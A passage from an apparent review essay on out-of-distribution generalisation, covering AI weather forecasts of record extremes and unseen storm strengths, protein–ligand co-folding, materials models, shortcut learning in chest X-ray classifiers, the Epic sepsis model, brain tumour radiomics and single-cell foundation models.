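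However, checkable answers do not guarantee success. All the puzzles and games in the table were checkable, yet some models nearly mastered the puzzles and failed at the games. The small models in the "mirage" experiments failed on letter puzzles that a few lines of code can check. Epoch's invention task also had a measurable result, since an experiment shows how much a training method helps. But each experiment takes time and money, while a computer can check a step in a proof cheaply and with certainty. The time and money that checking takes may therefore matter as much as whether it is possible.

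Exact checks are not always necessary either. Performance on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, although people still had to judge the work. A computer can check parts of some of the skills involved, such as writing code, and competence in those parts may carry over to the rest of a project. Developers can also train models on human ratings or other models' judgments, which are less reliable than a proof checker but still useful.

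Checkability therefore explains the pattern of successes better than familiarity does, but it does not clearly separate successes from failures. The tasks compared also differ in many other ways, including length, the skills they require and how often developers have practised on them. A fairer test would use common and newly invented tasks of similar length and difficulty, including some with answers that a computer can check and some with answers that need human judgment.

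ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in early 2027, may add some evidence. According to Faisal, the organisers believe that leading models can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The new test will instead measure what they call the "invention gap", with tasks that require models to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

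## Scientific and clinical models outside their training conditions

Developers can also check scientific and clinical models against real outcomes, such as whether a storm strengthens or a patient develops sepsis. Most of these models learn from one kind of data, such as weather records or brain scans, so they provide only indirect evidence about broad pretraining. They do show what happens when the training data lack some kind of case, and weather researchers have deliberately created such a gap.

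### Storms stronger than any in the training data

AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. FourCastNet, an early example, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next to forecast further. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained FourCastNet on the years 1979 to 2015 after removing strong tropical cyclones (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa to Category 5.

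The researchers prepared five training sets, trained five copies of the model on each, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong tropical cyclones | About the same |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed, also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
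| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | Many storms there fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Many storms there fell well below 970 hPa |

Removing a random quarter of the data did not hurt performance, so having less data can't explain why the third version failed. That version was trained on weaker cyclones and could not extrapolate to stronger ones. When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had already fallen below 988 hPa, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in its training data. For Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5.

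Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The first three versions were about as accurate as each other on global weather and on weaker cyclones. The version without strong cyclones also predicted storm paths about as well as the full version, because the large-scale winds that steer storms are not rare.

The third training set still contained pressures as low as those in a Category 5 storm, but they came from cyclones outside the tropics and did not help. Those cyclones draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical ones draw it from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. To cover an event, the training data therefore have to include a similar kind of event, not just a similar value of one variable.

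Strong storms from another ocean were similar enough to help a version of the model trained without strong Western Pacific storms. This surprised the researchers because the model's inputs implicitly reveal location, so it could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places. The transfer was incomplete, since this version matched the full version on only 3 of the 13 strong storms tested in the Western Pacific. However, excluding the Western Pacific storms removed about half of the strong storms in the data, so the shortfall may not reflect an important difference between storms in the two oceans.

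The model more likely failed because its training data lacked strong storms than because it had not learned the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards roughly balances the effects of rotation that push it outwards. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the training data had included strong storms. Yet the version trained on the full data forecast strong storms fairly well.

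The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues speculate that other AI weather models have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), they use the record rainfall in Dubai in 2024 to distinguish extrapolation from "translocation", in which a model applies what it has learned from similar events in other regions. Weather that is unprecedented in one place can still resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data.

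One remedy might be to add artificial storms to the training data, as Hakim and Agrawal (2026) suggest in *Gray Swan Factory*. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until a weather model produced a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Whether this would help depends on how realistic the storms are, since a model trained on them would also learn their errors.

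### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A larger comparison at first seemed to confirm that AI models cannot extrapolate. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which temperature or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each point on the map and each time of day separately. Three AI models mostly beat the leading European physics model on ordinary days, but the physics model did better on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken.

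Later papers dispute what this pattern means. The AI models had learned to minimise squared error, and the best way to do that is to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 38 degrees, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the record is 40. The best forecast is then 38. The chance of a new record is 16 percent, and record days average about 41 degrees, so the forecast is on average 3 degrees too low on those days. On days above 42 degrees, it is on average 4.7 degrees too low. Errors can therefore grow with the margin of the record without any failure to extrapolate. The physics model instead simulates one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes extremes.

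Because choosing cases by their outcome can favour models that forecast too many extremes, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. The physics model still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends strongly on the measure, and that AI models generally do better when false alarms count for more than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared the models after recalibrating each one's forecasts in the same way. Two of the AI models that Zhang and colleagues had tested then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for records.

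Newer AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread indicates how likely each outcome is. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, compared two of them with the European physics ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average of

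(forecast probability of a record − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it stands. Three days ahead, the AI models' scores for heat records were 21 and 24 percent better than the physics ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 percent, so most of that gap was easy to fix, but the corrected ensemble still had worse Brier scores than the AI models.

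Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on the same year and also found them better than the physics ensemble for heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. The advantage for heat grew at thresholds further beyond the old record. Much of it came from fewer false alarms, because the physics ensemble forecast the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 occasions when such heat did occur, two of the AI models forecast it worse than the physics ensemble. The result also depends on which weather reconstruction is used to score the forecasts. With the alternative to ERA5, three of the four AI models generally did worse than the physics ensemble on heat that only just exceeded the old record.

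Results for cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that Google's FGN model forecast storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. However, it underestimated peak winds, which the physics ensemble predicted more accurately. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that an earlier model, Pangu-Weather, beat physics models on typhoon paths overall but did worse on the few typhoons that turned suddenly.

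The 2026 results refute the general claim that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records. They do not overturn the cyclone experiment, because the models tested had trained on strong storms and on hot weather from around the world, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a new local record may resemble conditions the model has met elsewhere. The objection about averages does not explain the cyclone result, because every version of FourCastNet had the same training objective, yet only the one trained without strong cyclones failed so badly.

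### Molecules and materials unlike known ones

Drug researchers use co-folding models to predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule, called a ligand, that binds to it. These models learn from known structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025) built the Runs N' Poses benchmark from 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after the models' training cutoff. For each structure, they measured how closely the ligand's true position resembled that of a ligand in the training data. Their measure combines the overlap of chemical features, such as charged groups, with the volume the two ligands share, and is lower when the two bind at different sites on the protein.

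The accuracy of co-folding models fell as the structures became less like those in the training data. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) summarises the finding as the models largely memorising how ligands sit in proteins. Structures released after training ended were evidently not always novel, because many new structures resemble old ones. Memorisation is useful to a chemist who is modifying a known drug, since related molecules often bind in similar ways, but it's less useful for a new kind of drug.

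The trend alone does not prove that unfamiliarity causes the errors. Ligands unlike any known ones may be harder to place for other reasons, such as being larger or more flexible. Testing the same cases with a method that does not learn from known structures would help separate the two explanations.

Work in 2026 has refined the test without changing the main result. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* points out that the benchmark measured similarity only for the true position. It also measures similarity for the positions a model proposes, which can reveal when the model is copying. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) evaluates new models on the least familiar structures, with 0 to 20 percent similarity. This test includes only 90 ligands, so if a model places half of them correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Small improvements on unfamiliar cases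 would therefore be hard to detect. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) compares 25 predictions for the same ligand and finds that closer agreement among them is a sign of greater accuracy, which offers a partial safeguard.

In materials science, many tests of extrapolation have turned out to be easier than they look. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict properties such as a compound's energy after removing every compound that contained a particular element. In other tests they removed a whole row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal structure. Many of these tests required only interpolation, because the remaining compounds still surrounded the missing ones. A model that has never trained on a potassium compound may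 have trained on many compounds of sodium and rubidium, two elements that behave much like potassium.

More data helped little on the tests that did fall outside the range of the training data. Larger datasets mostly improved interpolation, but a researcher who averaged over all the tests could easily conclude that they improve extrapolation. The experiments on image styles had a similar problem, because removing the pictures closest to each test sketch left millions of other renditions in the training data.

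### Chest X-rays and hospital cues

Clinical models often face a shift in how hospitals collect data. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such systems relied on features other than signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. Developers had typically taken X-rays of Covid patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a system could predict the diagnosis by recognizing the source.

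DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a model at an outside hospital is not enough, because a shortcut may work there too. For example, a model can identify collapsed lungs in X-rays from the chest tubes used to treat them, which may appear in both hospitals' images.

The way people assemble a dataset can keep shortcuts out of it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* (2023) describes models built to detect one suspected cue at a time, such as image sharpness. If such a "detective" can tell Covid X-rays from the others, the cue is a possible shortcut. This test revealed shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from a single site, so a variety of hospitals cannot explain its result.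 The test rules out only the cues that the detectives can detect.

### The Epic sepsis model

The software company Epic supplies hospitals with a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital system. Its AUC, which reflects how well it ranks patients with sepsis above the others, was 0.63. Chance gives 0.5, and Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

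Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a clear improvement on the Michigan result, but performance still varied a great deal between institutions, and most alerts were false. The paper recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

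The scoring method can affect the sepsis model's measured performance as much as the choice of hospital does. The model updates its prediction repeatedly during a stay, and most studies use only the highest prediction for each patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 with this method, but only 0.62 when every prediction is counted separately. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. All of these figures come from the same 31,951 hospitalisations, so distribution shift does not explain the difference. The AUC of 0.63 from 2021 can therefore be compared fairly with another study's figure only if both studies scored the model in the same way.

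A larger share of a model's alerts can also be false at a new hospital because fewer patients there have the disease, even if the model detects it just as accurately. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly raises an alert for 10 percent of other patients. In a hospital where 10 percent of patients have sepsis, 47 percent of its alerts will be correct, but where only 3 percent have it, 20 percent of alerts will be correct. Staff at the second hospital will have more reason to ignore the alerts.

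### Telling brain tumours apart

Surgeons treat glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, differently from a metastasis, which has spread from elsewhere in the body, but the two can look alike on MRI scans. *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that combined 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The studies used radiomics, in which software extracts numerical features from a scan and a model uses them to classify the tumour.

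| Where researchers tested the models | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| On data from the original setting | 88.9% | 83.0% |
| On patients from other centres | 83.8% | 80.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a model detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly rules out. Out of 100 positive cases, the models missed about 16 at other centres instead of 11. The extra missed cases matter for patients, but the models still detected about 84. The two averages may come from different models, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much sensitivity one model loses when it is used at another hospital.

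Yesil also stresses that models detected only 70.6 percent of metastases when they had to consider a third type of tumour. The drop is not evidence about changed conditions, because the third type made the task harder.

An average can conceal large differences between centres. *Amide proton transfer and arterial spin labeling for non-invasive molecular stratification of glioma* (2026) describes models trained on Dutch patients to predict the grade and a genetic feature of brain tumours from an MRI measurement. Their AUCs were 0.82 to 0.85 on one outside dataset and 0.64 to 0.67 on another. Testing on only one of these datasets would have given a misleading picture, although some of the difference may be chance because the second had only 42 patients.

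None of these clinical studies tests whether broader training helps, because the models were specialised and the researchers did not vary the training data as Lin and Heckel did for MRI reconstruction. A failure at a new hospital shows that the original data were too narrow, but not how a model with broad medical pretraining would perform.

### Broadly pretrained models of cells

Biologists have built single-cell foundation models, whose training more closely resembles that of language models. They pretrain these models on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. The developers hope the models will learn from such broad data how genes affect one another, and so predict the results of experiments nobody has run, such as switching a particular gene on or off.

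Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. In one test, biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the activity of other genes for the remaining pairs. The simplest serious rival just added the two separate effects:

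predicted activity = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − normal activity

If a gene's normal activity is 5.0 on a logarithmic scale, and it rises to 6.0 when A changes and to 5.5 when B changes, the method adds the two increases and predicts 6.5 for both changes together. It uses no data on pairs, but all the deep-learning models made substantially larger errors.

Adding the effects is hard to beat because most pairs of genes do not interact strongly. Only about 4 percent of the measured effects differed clearly from the sum. The additive method cannot predict these exceptions, so the foundation models could have outperformed it there. However, none identified them better than a method that always predicts no change from normal activity. Many of the models' predictions hardly varied from one gene change to another.

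In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes left unchanged in their training experiments. None consistently beat a small linear model, or even a method that always predicted the average of the training results. The researchers checked whether greater size helped in only one model, UCE, and its 4-layer and 33-layer versions performed equally well.

The linear model consistently beat everything else when it was pretrained on data from gene-change experiments in a different cell line. Its predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. Pretraining on the much larger collections of ordinary cells gave only a small benefit. Those collections are broad, but they mostly record unaltered cells, so they lack the variation the task requires. As with the ocean basins, models transferred best from data about the same kind of event in different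 surroundings.

The comparison used four datasets, all from cancer cells, which at least one of the foundation models had deliberately excluded from its pretraining. Other groups have since reached similar conclusions with different data. *Systema* (2025) reports that simple averages performed about as well as established methods on ten datasets, and *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) presents a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models Across Four Datasets* reported the same pattern in a related task, predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus. However, it tested specialised models rather than foundation models.

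*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), a review, cites several newer benchmarks that use measures on which foundation models do better, but it leaves the question open. The choice of measure matters because a prediction can be close on average across a thousand genes but miss the few that change most, which may be the ones a biologist wants to find. A foundation model that found those genes would be useful even if its average error were higher, but it would still have to be more useful than a simple model trained on the right experiments.
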